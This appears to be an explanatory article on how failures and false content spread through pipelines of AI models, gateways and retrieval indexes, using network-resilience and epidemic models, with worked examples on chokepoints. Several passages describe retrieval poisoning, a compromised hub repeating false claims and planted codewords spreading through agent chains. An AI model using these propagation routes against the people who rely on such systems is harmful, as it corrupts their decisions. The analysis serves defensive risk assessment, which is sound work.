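# Chokepoints and cascading compromise in systems built from many AI models

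## What a multi-model pipeline is and how one part can harm the rest

A multi-model pipeline is a software application that combines several AI models with databases, search tools and ordinary code. In a customer-service chatbot, one model may find the relevant help pages, another write the reply and a third screen it for forbidden content. Researchers also call such applications compound AI systems. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, traces that name to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research group. The survey uses the name for any framework that joins large language models (LLMs, which read and write text) to external components under a common design. It excludes models that have only been trained further, without external components.

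*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry in which companies build their products from other companies' models, data and cloud services. Many applications therefore depend on the same few parts, and a problem in one of them can affect applications whose owners have no dealings with each other.

### One question, followed through the parts

Suppose an employee asks the firm's travel assistant which hotels in Oslo fit the company's spending limit. The firm's travel rules weren't in the training data of the LLM behind the assistant, so the assistant has to look them up. The firm stores its documents with an index made by an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The models in Google's *Embeddings* documentation produce 3,072 numbers per text by default. The search software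 sends the employee's question to the same embedding model, compares the new list with the stored ones and fetches the few passages whose lists are closest. The assistant then puts those passages into the LLM's input along with the question. This process is called retrieval, and *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) gives the usual reason for using it, which is that training data are poorly suited to tasks that need frequently updated knowledge.

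The assistant sends its request to the LLM's provider through a gateway, a server between the firm's applications and the companies whose models they use. One existing gateway, LiteLLM, offers a single address for more than 100 providers. The gateway checks that the assistant has permission, applies the firm's filters, records the request and forwards it with the key the provider requires. The reply comes back by the same route. The model that wrote it may be a base model or one made from a base model by further training, compression or merging.

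Once the assistant has the spending limit, it uses agents to find hotels. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) describes an agent as a model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that lets it plan, remember and use tools. One agent reads the limit and searches booking sites. A second reads the first agent's shortlist, checks the dates and writes the answer for the employee. Each makes its own requests through the gateway, and the second agent sees only the text that the first passed on, not the travel rules. If the index held a wrong limit, the second agent would receive it with nothing to mark it as doubtful. And if the assistant files its answer in the document store, the pipeline may retrieve that answer and use it as a source for a later question.

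Errors can build up along such a route even when every part works as designed. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the hypothetical case of a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and a model writes a therapeutic reply to a crisis. The employee's passing complaint is now on file as a formal report. Each company in the chain sees only the part it manages. The number of parts also depends on who is counting. The customer of a content-moderation service sees one component, while the provider sees a model, several filters and a review queue.

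### Loss, corruption and shared weakness

It helps to draw the whole arrangement as a network. Each component or organisation is a node, and an edge runs from one node to another when the first supplies or informs the second. Cen and colleagues use the same picture for organisations, and call everything that lies on a directed path from a node its descendants. The reach of a node *v* is this set:

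R(*v*) = all nodes *w* such that a path of edges leads from *v* to *w*.

The definition obscures the fact that different harms spread through different kinds of connections. An application may need a part in order to run, trust its output, or contain a copy of it.

Losing a part is the simplest case. When a provider goes down or withdraws a product, anything that depends on that part stops or runs worse. People usually notice quickly. The remedy is a substitute, which a gateway can often supply by sending requests to another provider.

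Corruption works differently because the component keeps running. An attacker who compromises a component controls its actions, data and output while other components still trust it. Those components may act on false output or lose secrets they handed over, such as keys and private messages. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes how this could happen on an electricity grid. An attacker alters a source from which a grid operator's AI assistant retrieves documents. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, an operator under time pressure accepts it, and neighbouring systems come under strain. Harm that spreads from node to node like this is a cascade. A fallback that waits for a component to stop responding does not protect against this, because a compromised component responds normally. Replacing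 the component also cannot recover secrets that have already leaked.

A shared weakness can harm several systems even if nothing passes between them. Two companies that have never exchanged data may run models derived from the same earlier model, and one malicious input may then work on both. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and it can happen without an attacker. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, warned in 2025 that reliance on a few pre-trained models could push many institutions towards similar behaviour and so amplify market swings. It added that there was still little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affected market outcomes.

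Thapa and colleagues list shared models under "cross-system propagation", alongside true cascades. That is reasonable for a catalogue of risks, but the two need different defences. Cutting the links between two power companies stops a cascade from spreading from one to the other, but it doesn't remove a flaw that both already have because they use the same model.

With the same users, a base model's reach can be close to zero for one kind of harm and very large for another. Suppose its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and later deletes them. Anyone who has already downloaded a copy can keep using it. The FSB notes that firms can store such open-weight models on their own machines and so depend less on the provider. Tampering with the published file after they download it doesn't harm their copies either, though it endangers anyone who downloads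 the file later. But if the weights had a flaw before anyone copied them, every copy has it, and models made from those copies may inherit it. Deleting the original doesn't remove the flaw from any of them.

This protection does not apply to a model that customers can use only through the provider's service. If the provider withdraws the model, everything that depends on it loses access at once.

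### Hubs and chokepoints

A hub is a node with far more links than the average node. A chokepoint is a node that many others depend on and cannot quickly replace or route around. Many nodes are both, and people often treat the words as synonyms, but the number of links a node has doesn't show how long it would take to replace.

In finance, the FSB separates the criticality of a service, the concentration of its suppliers and its substitutability, and it lists "time to switch between AI services" as something authorities could track. It found little sign that authorities were assessing the substitutability of AI services in depth. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), a law on the digital resilience of financial firms, makes substitutability one test of whether a technology supplier is critical. The criteria, reprinted in Advisera's *Article 31*, include a lack of real alternatives,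 "even partial". A follow-up rule, reprinted in Advisera's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 5*, measures substitutability by the share of financial firms for which no other supplier has the capacity to provide the same services.

An application can sometimes switch AI gateways or providers by changing the address and key, because many of them accept requests in the same format. Replacing an embedding model is much harder and slower. Google warns that the numbers from its two current embedding models are incompatible, and that customers who switch to the newer one must reprocess all their existing data. For an index of hundreds of millions of documents, that takes days of computing on specialised chips, according to *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

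*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) proposes a shortcut in which a small trained translation layer converts the new model's numbers into the old model's format, so that the old index can stay in service. It recovered 95–99% of the retrieval quality of a full rebuild. Zhao and colleagues object that an adapter should be compared with the old model instead, because it is worth having in an upgrade only if it beats that model. In one typical upgrade, the old model placed 83% of the relevant documents in its top ten results and the new one 88%. An adapter needed about 95% of the new model's score to match the old model, and the best of five types reached 64%. Across all their tests, adapters beat the old model only when the old and new models were both LLM-based and from the same family, and then by a negligible margin.

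Their objection is right for a planned upgrade, but a lower standard is acceptable in an emergency. If the provider has withdrawn the old embedding model, nobody can convert new questions into the old format, so the index is useless even if it is intact. An adapter that finds a little over half of the relevant documents would then be a tolerable stopgap during the rebuild.

### A firm with 20 applications

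Take a firm with 20 AI applications. All 20 send their requests through one gateway. Of these, 14 run on copies of one base model, which the firm has downloaded, and 12 retrieve documents from one index. The number of applications that each part can affect depends on what goes wrong:

| Part | Part is lost | Part is corrupted today | Flaw shared through copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 20 | 20 | 0 |
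| Document index | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Base model, downloaded | 0 | 0 until the next download | 14 |
| Base model, used through its provider | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The gateway and the index score zero in the last column because the applications use them without containing copies of them. A bug in the gateway does damage by letting someone stop or corrupt the gateway, and that damage is already included in the other columns.

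The gateway ranks first for both loss and corruption, the index second and the downloaded base model last. The base model ranks first for shared weakness. If the firm used the same model through its provider instead of downloading it, the model would rank above the index on every measure. A security team that ranked these parts only once, by number of users, would get the order right for some threats and badly wrong for others.

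These figures are upper limits, and they count only direct dependants. A false document in the index affects only the questions that retrieve it. But corruption in the index can reach 17 applications if 5 of the 8 that do not use it read reports written by the 12 that do. Harms can also combine. If a planted document works only on models with the base model's flaw, it threatens the applications that use both the index and the base model, which number at least 14 + 12 − 20 = 6 and at most 12.

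Recovery time changes the ranking again. Suppose the firm needs 2 hours to point its applications directly at their models if the gateway fails, and 3 days to rebuild the index if the provider withdraws its embedding model without notice (both durations are invented). Losing the gateway stops 20 applications for 2 hours, or 40 application-hours. Losing the embedding model leaves 12 applications without their documents for 72 hours, or 864 application-hours, over 20 times as many. The embedding model is therefore the worse chokepoint, even though the gateway is the hub and the embedding model may have only one outgoing edge, to the index, in a diagram of the firm. A week's notice would remove most of the problem, since the firm could keep using the old index while it built the new one.

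### What each kind of evidence can show

Network theory can be used to calculate how far harm would spread through a system, given its topology (which components are linked) and a rule for how harm crosses a link. This is a good way to find fragile patterns of links, but the results rest on the assumption that AI components actually pass on harm according to the rule.

Cen and colleagues used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations and other actors. The map omits private deals, and it is densest around 36 model providers because the search started from them. A press release about a partnership also doesn't show how soon either partner could manage without the other, so such a map identifies hubs more reliably than chokepoints.

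Researchers can establish causes through experiments in which they corrupt one part of a test system, leave the rest alone and measure what changes. They often report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack achieved its stated aim. These experiments are limited by their scale. Thapa and colleagues point out that research testbeds usually have clear boundaries, whereas real infrastructure shares AI components across whole sectors.

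Incident reports come from systems in use and can prove that a route for harm exists. They cannot show how often harm occurs that way, because they cover only what somebody noticed and chose to disclose. There is also little published evidence on how failures spread between systems. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues retained, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence, and only 23 dealt with such spread. Their search ended in January 2026, and the counts measure how much was written on each topic, not how often these events happened.

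## Network theory on losing the most connected nodes

Network theorists study the loss of a component by deleting a node and its edges from a map of the network and checking what stays connected. Their best-known result is that a network with a few large hubs can lose most of its nodes by accident and stay connected, but quickly breaks into separate pieces if someone removes the hubs. Physicists worked this out around 2000, mostly with the Internet in mind. The result is relevant to AI because many applications rely on a few models and gateways, although the theory covers parts that disappear, not parts that an attacker has taken over.

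### Random and targeted removal

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 edges. A node's degree is its number of edges, and since every edge has two ends, the mean degree was 4. In the homogeneous network, edges joined random pairs of nodes, so most nodes had a degree close to 4. The other network grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many edges. This produced a few large hubs and many nodes with only two or three edges. The share of nodes with degree *k* fell off roughly as 1/*k*³. Researchers call a network scale-free when its degrees follow a power law like this.

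The team then deleted nodes, either at random, as accidents might, or starting with the most connected, as an attacker would. They tracked path length, the average number of steps on the shortest route between two nodes. In the scale-free network, path length did not change when 5% of the nodes failed at random, but it doubled when the team removed the 5% with the most edges. In the homogeneous network, it rose slowly and by about the same amount under both kinds of deletion. Targeted deletion did more damage in the scale-free network because it removed more edges. In a scale-free network of this kind, the most connected 5% of nodes hold about 26% of all edge ends, while a random 5% hold about 5%.

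A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each a whole network such as that of an internet provider, behaved like the scale-free model. Deleting 2.5% of the nodes at random left path length unchanged, but deleting the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The map broke apart once about 3% of the nodes had been deleted in this targeted way. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke apart when the most connected 6.7% were deleted.

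Two of the three physicists, Albert and Barabási, later gave a much higher figure for random failure. In *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks* (2002), they reported that path length on the same Internet map stayed the same even after 60% of the nodes had failed. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because they measured path length only within the largest surviving cluster, so the average excluded any node cut off from it.

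Crucitti, Latora and colleagues showed in *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks* that average path length can be a badly misleading measure of damage. They repeated the node-removal experiment with 5,000 nodes and 10,000 edges. Removing the most connected 10% of nodes raised the scale-free network's average path length to 30 steps, but removing 20% reduced it to 4, lower than before the attack, because only small fragments were left to measure. They preferred efficiency, the average of 1/distance over all pairs of nodes, which counts an unreachable pair as zero. Efficiency fell from 0.24 to 0.12 when they removed the most connected 2% of nodes and hardly changed when 2% failed at random.

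### The threshold for falling apart

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, found a formula for how many nodes a network can lose before it breaks up. The formula works for any randomly wired network, however many links each node has.

1. Follow a random edge to the node at its end. A node with ten edges is ten times as likely to be there as a node with one. The average degree of nodes reached this way is therefore higher than the ordinary average. It equals K, the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree.
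2. One of that node's edges is the one just followed, so on average K − 1 edges lead onward. If this number is above 1, the trail keeps branching and one cluster takes in a large part of the network. If it is below 1, the trail dies out and the network consists of small pieces.
3. When a share *f* of the nodes fails at random, each onward edge leads to a surviving node with probability 1 − *f*. The average number of usable onward edges drops to (1 − *f*)(K − 1). The network breaks up when this reaches 1:

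*f* = 1 − 1/(K − 1)

In a homogeneous network with mean degree 4, K is 5 and the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Hubs raise the threshold because K depends on the squares of the degrees. A node of degree 200 adds 40,000 to the sum of squares, as much as 10,000 nodes of degree 2. If the degrees follow a power law 1/*k*^γ with γ between 2 and 3, K keeps growing as the network grows, and the threshold approaches 1. For the Internet, Cohen and colleagues took γ to be about 2.5, which makes K roughly the cube root of the number of nodes. With a million nodes, K is about 100, so accidents would have to destroy about 99% of them to reach the threshold.

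The value of 0.75 contradicts Albert and colleagues, who reported that their homogeneous network broke up at 0.28. *Nature* printed an *Erratum* to their paper in January 2001. Albert and Barabási's review and a more recent one, *Network resilience* (2020), both give the theoretical threshold for such networks as 1 − 1/(mean degree), which is 0.75 at mean degree 4.

Targeted removal needs one more step. The review treats the loss of the hubs as the loss of every edge that led to them. The number of usable onward edges, or branching factor, is then

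B = (sum of *k*(*k* − 1) over the surviving nodes) / (sum of *k* over all the original nodes)

where *k* is a node's degree before the attack. The network holds together if B is above 1. Applied to the two networks of 2000, with nodes removed in order of their original degree, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Network (mean degree 4) | Reported in 2000 | Random removal, calculated | Targeted removal, calculated |
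|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Scale-free | 0.18 (targeted) | Approaches 1 as the network grows | 0.17 |

The reported figure for an attack on the scale-free network holds up well. The homogeneous network comes out much tougher than the paper suggested, but an attacker who targets its most connected nodes still needs to remove only about half as many as would have to fail at random. Crucitti and colleagues also saw a clear gap between targeted and random removal in their homogeneous network once they removed larger shares of its nodes.

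Cohen, Erez and colleagues note in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* that an attack becomes disruptive before the network reaches its threshold.

### An example with ten hubs

Suppose a network has 10 hubs of degree 200 and 990 other nodes of degree 2. The degrees sum to 2,000 + 1,980 = 3,980, and their squares sum to 400,000 + 3,960 = 403,960. K is therefore 403,960/3,980, or about 101.5. The threshold for random removal is then 1 − 1/100.5, or about 99%.

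Removing just the 10 hubs, 1% of the nodes, gives B = 1,980/3,980, or about 0.50, because each remaining node has degree 2 and adds 2 × 1 = 2 to the numerator. The network breaks into fragments of about two nodes each.

If the 990 ordinary nodes have degree 4 instead, the degrees add up to 5,960. Removing the hubs now leaves B = (990 × 4 × 3)/5,960, or about 1.99, so the network survives, with about 98% of the remaining nodes in a single cluster. The hubs are the same size as before, but the other nodes now have enough edges among themselves to stay connected without them.

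The formulas assume a very large network, so these results are most accurate for networks such as one with a million nodes in the same proportions. With only 1,000 nodes, random wiring would put about 10 parallel edges between each pair of hubs when the ordinary nodes have degree 2, and about 7 when they have degree 4. If each pair of hubs has just one edge, the two branching factors become about 0.04 and 1.55, but the outcomes don't change.

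How this applies to AI depends on what an edge represents. Extra edges help in the example because each is another route. In a multi-model pipeline, many edges lead to parts that the application needs all at once, and adding more of these edges makes the application more fragile. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of being down, independently of the others. An application that can use any one of four suppliers fails 0.01% of the time, while one that needs all four fails 34% of the time.

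### Overload cascades

Removing a node can do more harm than leaving a gap, because in practice its work often moves to other nodes, which may not have room for it. Motter and Lai modeled this in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002). Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route, and a node's load is the number of routes that pass through it. Each node can carry its normal load plus a fixed margin. When a node fails, traffic takes new routes, any node pushed past its capacity fails too, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

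In scale-free networks of about 5,000 nodes with 20% spare capacity, removing the single most loaded node shut down or disconnected over 3,000 others. Even with 100% spare capacity, the largest cluster shrank by more than 20%. Removing random nodes did little damage on average. A homogeneous network in which every node had three edges suffered no cascade even with 5% spare capacity, while losing one key node in a comparable scale-free network with the same spare capacity shrank its largest cluster by more than 90%.

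The results for the western United States power grid are the most useful for finding chokepoints, because counting edges would have missed the grid's most dangerous nodes. Its 4,941 nodes have fairly similar degrees, and removing the one with the most edges did not set off a large cascade. Removing a node with a very high load did, and it cut the largest cluster to less than half its original size, even with a 100% margin.

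The same arithmetic applies to gateways that switch to another model provider when one goes down. Suppose three providers carry 50%, 35% and 15% of all requests, and each can handle 20% more than its current load. If the smallest fails, the other two can absorb its requests. If the largest fails, the other two can handle only 60% of all requests, including their own. When a provider with share *s* fails, the others need spare capacity of at least *s*/(1 − *s*) of their current load to replace it, which is 100% if the failed provider carried half of all requests. A fallback that works when one firm tests it could therefore fail when every firm uses it on the same day.

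Unlike the nodes in this model, real providers can refuse extra requests and keep serving the rest. That stops the cascade, though some users still go without service. Motter found a similar remedy for the model in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*. Shutting down nodes with small loads after the first failure, but before the overload spreads, can drastically reduce the damage because these nodes put more traffic into the network than they carry for others.

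*Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (2018) examines larger attacks on the same model and finds that most of the network survives if the share of nodes removed is below a critical value, but the network disintegrates if the share is above it.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled this as two networks in which each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main cluster of its own network.

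If two homogeneous networks have mean degree 4 and the first loses 40% of its nodes, the partners of those nodes in the second fail too, which leaves 60% of each network. Some of the survivors in the first network are now cut off from its main cluster, so they and their partners stop working, and 53% remain. The second network has different edges, so these losses cut off other nodes there, and 43% remain. The next round leaves 39%, and after about 15 rounds nothing is left in either network. A single network with the same mean degree would have kept 53% of its nodes after the same initial loss.

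To avoid collapse, the share of nodes that survive must exceed 2.4554 divided by the mean degree. At mean degree 4 this is about 61%, so losing about 39% of the nodes destroys both networks, whereas a single network can lose 75% before it collapses. The paired networks also collapse suddenly, with about 31% of the nodes still working just above the threshold and none just below it. A single network's main cluster, by contrast, shrinks smoothly towards zero as it nears its threshold.

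Hubs no longer protect against random failures here. With the mean degree held at 4, networks with more unequal degrees collapsed after fewer random failures, the reverse of the result for a single network. A hub may depend on a poorly connected partner node, and it fails when that node fails. The firm in the earlier example had this kind of dependency, since its document index served 12 applications but stopped working without one embedding model.

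Most real systems are less fragile than the model, which gives every node exactly one partner and no backup, and makes the dependence mutual. Many AI dependencies run only one way, as when an application needs its model provider but the provider can operate without the application. Loops do occur, for instance if a cloud company's engineers rely on an AI assistant that runs in the same cloud. Without a loop, a failure can still spread down the chain, but it cannot return to cause further rounds of failures.

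### Disputes over the theory

Much of the early work assumed that real networks are scale-free. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 927 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and other fields. Only 4% met their strictest criteria, which require that the power law has an exponent between 2 and 3 and that alternative curves almost never fit better. The loosest criteria were met by 52%. *A Bayesian model for sparse graphs with flexible degree distribution* (2018) replies that a finite network can depart noticeably from a pure power law even if the process that generates it is scale-free, so a strict test will tend to reject such a network.

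Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, refitted 3,440 lists of degrees from the same collection. These fits use only the nodes above some minimum degree, and many nodes may tie at the cut-off. In 9.9% of the lists, the number of tied nodes included could move the estimated exponent across the value at which the random-removal threshold starts to approach 1.

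This weakens any claim that a particular network is practically immune to accidents because it is scale-free. It does little to weaken the case against hubs, because Cohen and colleagues' formula works with any list of degrees, and the ten-hub network above doesn't follow a power law. Researchers can likewise count the edges between AI models without settling which curve fits the counts.

A second dispute concerns the Internet map. According to *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, such maps record business relationships between network operators, so it is unclear what it would mean to "attack and disable" a node such as Sprintlink, which is not a machine that someone can switch off. The maps also omit how routing software detects and reacts to a broken connection. *Internet topology at the router and autonomous system level*, by Vázquez, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, supports the maps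 by confirming scale-free patterns both among individual routers and among operators' networks, along with a hierarchy that simple models lack. But this finding describes the Internet's shape and does not show what happens when a large operator fails, so it does not answer the objection. The same objection applies to the map of the AI industry by Cen and colleagues, whose nodes are mostly organisations. A large AI company is unlikely to vanish overnight, and an outage usually takes down only one of its services.

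The most serious objection for AI is that a connected network may still not work. Albert and Barabási say they consider only topology, but their review describes one study that comes closer to the problem of supply. Ecologists deleted species from food webs and counted how many others lost the species they depended on. Random deletions caused few of these secondary extinctions, even after a large share of species had gone. When the ecologists deleted the most connected species first, all the remaining species in one web had lost the species they depended on by the time about 16% were gone. The contrast between random and targeted deletion therefore holds for at least one kind of dependence as well as for connection.

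The theory of targeted removal does not carry over to compromise. *Towards attack tolerant networks* gives the internet's name servers and the keys behind secure websites as examples of networks in which a compromised node puts communication at risk. Such a node keeps all its edges, so cluster size, path length and efficiency show no damage even when an attacker controls a network's main gateway. The operators may have to disconnect the gateway themselves. The formulas for targeted removal apply only then, as an estimate of how much the disconnection will damage the network.

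## Network theory on false content spreading from a central node

Network theorists use models from epidemiology to study how false content spreads from a compromised hub that keeps working, treating a false claim like an infection. In the simplest model, each node either holds the claim or does not. A node can pick up the claim from a neighbour, drop it after a check, and pick it up again later. Epidemiologists call this the susceptible-infected-susceptible model and use it for diseases such as flu that leave no lasting immunity.

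### The spreading threshold

The model has two parameters. The adoption chance *b* is the probability that a node picks up the claim in one round from one neighbour that holds it. The correction rate *d* is the probability that a node holding the claim drops it in one round. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that node *i* holds the claim, its value in the next round follows in five steps:

1. A neighbour *j* passes the claim to *i* with probability *b* × *p*ⱼ, the chance that *j* holds it times the chance that *i* picks it up.
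2. If the neighbours are independent of each other, *i* escapes all of them with probability (1 − *bp*ⱼ) multiplied over every neighbour *j*.
3. Node *i* then holds the claim in the next round with probability (1 − *d*)*p*ᵢ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − the product from step 2). The first term covers a node that already held the claim and kept it, the second a node that has just picked it up.
4. While the claim is rare, every *p* is tiny and products of two of them are negligible. The expression shrinks to (1 − *d*)*p*ᵢ + *b* × (the sum of the neighbours' *p*ⱼ).
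5. Taking that sum for every node amounts to multiplying by the link matrix, a table with a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. Some patterns of values keep their proportions under this multiplication and only change in size. The largest factor by which such a pattern can grow is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ.

An early error settles into the fastest-growing pattern and changes by a factor of (1 − *d*) + *b*λ per round. It grows if

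*b*λ > *d*

For a star with one hub and five leaves, λ is √5, or about 2.24. If the hub starts at √5 and each leaf at 1, replacing every value with the sum of its neighbours' values gives the hub 5 and each leaf √5, so every value grows by a factor of √5.

Suppose six agents have *b* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.8. An error then grows only if λ is above 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67.

| Topology | Largest eigenvalue | Change per round | Small error |
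|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way chain | 1.80 | × 0.74 | Dies out |
| Star | 2.24 | × 0.87 | Dies out |
| Full mesh | 5 | × 1.70 | Grows |

In the mesh, the full expression in step 3 levels off at *p* = 0.34, so about two of the six agents hold the claim at any moment. With so few agents, all six will eventually be free of the claim at the same time, and after that it cannot return. If one agent starts with the claim, this takes 17 rounds on average.

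*Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, a 2008 paper by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, derived the condition for computer viruses as a threshold of 1/λ for the ratio *b*/*d*. An older rule put the threshold at one divided by the average degree, which can be badly wrong. The paper's map of the Internet had 11,461 nodes, with an average degree of 5.7 and a largest eigenvalue, λ, of 75, so the threshold was 0.013 rather than the 0.18 given by the older rule. In simulations on this map and five other networks, all starting with every node infected, infections died out below the new threshold and survived above it.

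Those simulations follow the same rules as the formula, so they test only the shortcut in step 2. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (Van Mieghem, 2014) shows that without the shortcut, 1/λ is a lower bound on the threshold. An infection below 1/λ dies out, but one slightly above it may die out too. The bound is very close for a full mesh and less accurate for a star. *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models* (Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi, 2016) also gives the star as a case where the bound is loose, and derives tighter conditions by tracking pairs of neighbours together.

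### Very unequal networks

*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) analysed 814 computer viruses recorded by *Virus Bulletin* from 1996 to 2000. Many disappeared within two months, but the rest had typical lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus software usually came out within days or weeks. The surviving viruses also stayed rare. In a homogeneous network, a virus should either spread widely or vanish unless its spreading rate is just above the threshold, and it was hard to believe that this was true of every surviving virus.

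They proposed that viruses spread over networks with large hubs, where the threshold falls towards zero as the network grows. They simulated scale-free networks of up to 8.5 million nodes with an average degree of 6. Infections persisted at low spreading rates (*r* = *b*/*d*), but in very few nodes. They calculated that the infected share is about 2e^(−1/(3*r*)) when *r* is small, which gives 0.25% of nodes at *r* = 0.05 and about 3 in a million at *r* = 0.025. A homogeneous network with the same average degree has a threshold of about 0.17, so an infection would die out there at either rate.

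The threshold here is 1/K, where K is again the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree. A large K protects a network against random failures, but it also lowers this threshold, which makes it easier for false content to spread. Cohen and colleagues estimated K at about 100 for an Internet of a million nodes, which gives a threshold of about 0.01. A claim could persist in that network even if nodes were 90 times as likely to drop it in a round as to pick it up from any one neighbour.

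Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010) later revised this explanation in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, showing that the threshold falls towards zero in any network whose largest hub keeps growing, whether or not its degrees follow a scale-free power law. A hub can keep an infection going by infecting many neighbours, recovering, and catching it again from one of them. The infection persists this way once *b*/*d* exceeds one divided by the square root of the hub's degree, which is 0.01 for a hub with 10,000 neighbours. The neighbours then carry the infection to the rest of the network.

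The mechanism works only if nodes can be reinfected. When Castellano and Pastor-Satorras gave recovered nodes permanent immunity, the threshold stayed near 0.31 in networks of different sizes, while 1/λ was between 0.06 and 0.11. This contradicts the conclusion of Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) that the threshold depends on λ in the same way for all standard disease models, including those with lifelong immunity. The two groups disagree only about what happens above 1/λ. Van Mieghem's proof that an infection dies out below 1/λ covers models with reinfection and models with permanent immunity.

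Whether an AI agent fits a model with immunity or one with reinfection depends on how it stores corrections. If the correction goes into notes that the agent reads every time, the agent may be close to immune. If the agent rereads an old conversation that still contains the false claim, it can pick the claim up again. "No threshold" is strictly true only of infinite networks. Van Mieghem points out that any finite network has a threshold above zero.

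### One-way pipelines

Many AI pipelines run in one direction, from a document store to a model, then to a second model, then to a user. *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026) proves that the largest eigenvalue of a network with one-way links is 0 if the network has no loops, 1 if it has loops that don't overlap, and more than 1 if loops overlap. In a pipeline without loops, *b*λ is therefore 0 however readily each stage accepts what it receives, so the threshold condition never predicts growth.

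An error at the source can still reach every stage. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a one-way chain of five AI agents, and an average of 92% of the agents ended up repeating a planted codeword. The mathematics is correct, but it counts an error as dying out even if the error passes through every stage once before disappearing, by which time the last stage may already have sent a payment.

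The useful quantities are the reach of the source and the chance that each step passes the error on. If the error gets through each of five steps with probability 0.9, it reaches the end in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of runs. At 0.3 per step, the figure is 0.24%. Repeated runs raise the risk. If the source stays corrupted for 1,000 separate runs, there is a 91% chance of at least one bad result at the end, even at 0.3 per step. Extra routes also raise it. At 0.9 per step, one two-step route delivers the error 81% of the time, and two separate ones deliver it at least once 96% of the time.

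*Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) describes the same weakness more generally. In networks with strongly one-way structure, a small disturbance can grow a great deal before it fades, even though the eigenvalue indicates that the system is stable. The paper finds this structure in networks from many fields. A store that feeds 100 applications is a simple example. If they all read one false document and *b* = 0.3, it spreads to an average of 30 of them in a single round, even though λ is still 0.

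If the pipeline saves its answers in the store from which it retrieves documents, the resulting loop raises λ from 0 to 1, and the condition for growth becomes *b* > *d*. A document store can easily meet this condition because people rarely correct old files, which keeps *d* low.

The eigenvalue λ can also understate the importance of a bridge. Chakrabarti and colleagues give the example of two equal groups, each fully linked internally, joined by a single node. They recommend protecting this bridge, although it has fewer links than the other nodes, because removing it lowers λ about twice as much as removing an ordinary member. But λ only falls from 6.80 to 6.77, which barely changes the threshold. The better reason to protect the bridge is that doing so keeps a false claim in the group where it began.

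### A hub that nobody corrects

Even with two-way links, the threshold is a poor guide to the early harm from a hub. In the star of six agents, if the hub starts with the false claim, an average of 1.7 agents hold it after one round (0.2 for the hub and 0.3 for each of the five leaves), the same as in the full mesh. If a leaf starts with the claim, the average is 0.5. The star's advantage over the mesh appears only in later rounds, when errors fade in the star and grow in the mesh.

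The errors fade because the hub in the model can drop the claim like any other node. If an attacker controls the hub and keeps repeating the claim, it never dies out, even though the topology is below the threshold. Each leaf repeatedly picks up and drops the claim, and in the long run holds it *b*/(*b* + *d*) of the time, which is 0.3/1.1, or 27%. Over ten rounds, 97% of leaves pick it up at least once.

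An error can also grow because the hub alone is slow to correct itself. *Heterogeneous Recovery Rates against SIS Epidemics in Directed Networks* (2014) gives a condition for errors to die out when nodes have different correction rates. For this star, the hub's rate times the leaves' rate must be at least 5*b*², which is 0.45. With a rate of 0.8 for all agents, the product is 0.64 and the error dies out. If only the hub's rate falls to 0.5, the product is 0.40 and the error grows. The average rate across the six agents would still be 0.75, above the 0.67 the basic formula requires, so an operator who checked only the average would think the team was safe.

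### Mixing views with a fixed hub

So far each node has either held the claim or not. Many harms are a matter of degree, such as an estimate that drifts or a preference that shifts. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, published a model of such gradual influence among people. In each round, an agent mixes its own starting view with the current views of the others:

new view = *g* × own starting view + (1 − *g*) × weighted average of the others' current views

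The weight *g* measures how firmly the agent holds to its starting view. An agent with *g* = 1 never changes its view, and sociologists call it stubborn. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) describes a variant in which the fixed view that anchors the agent can differ from its starting view and come from outside, for instance from the media. For an AI agent, the anchor could be its standing instructions.

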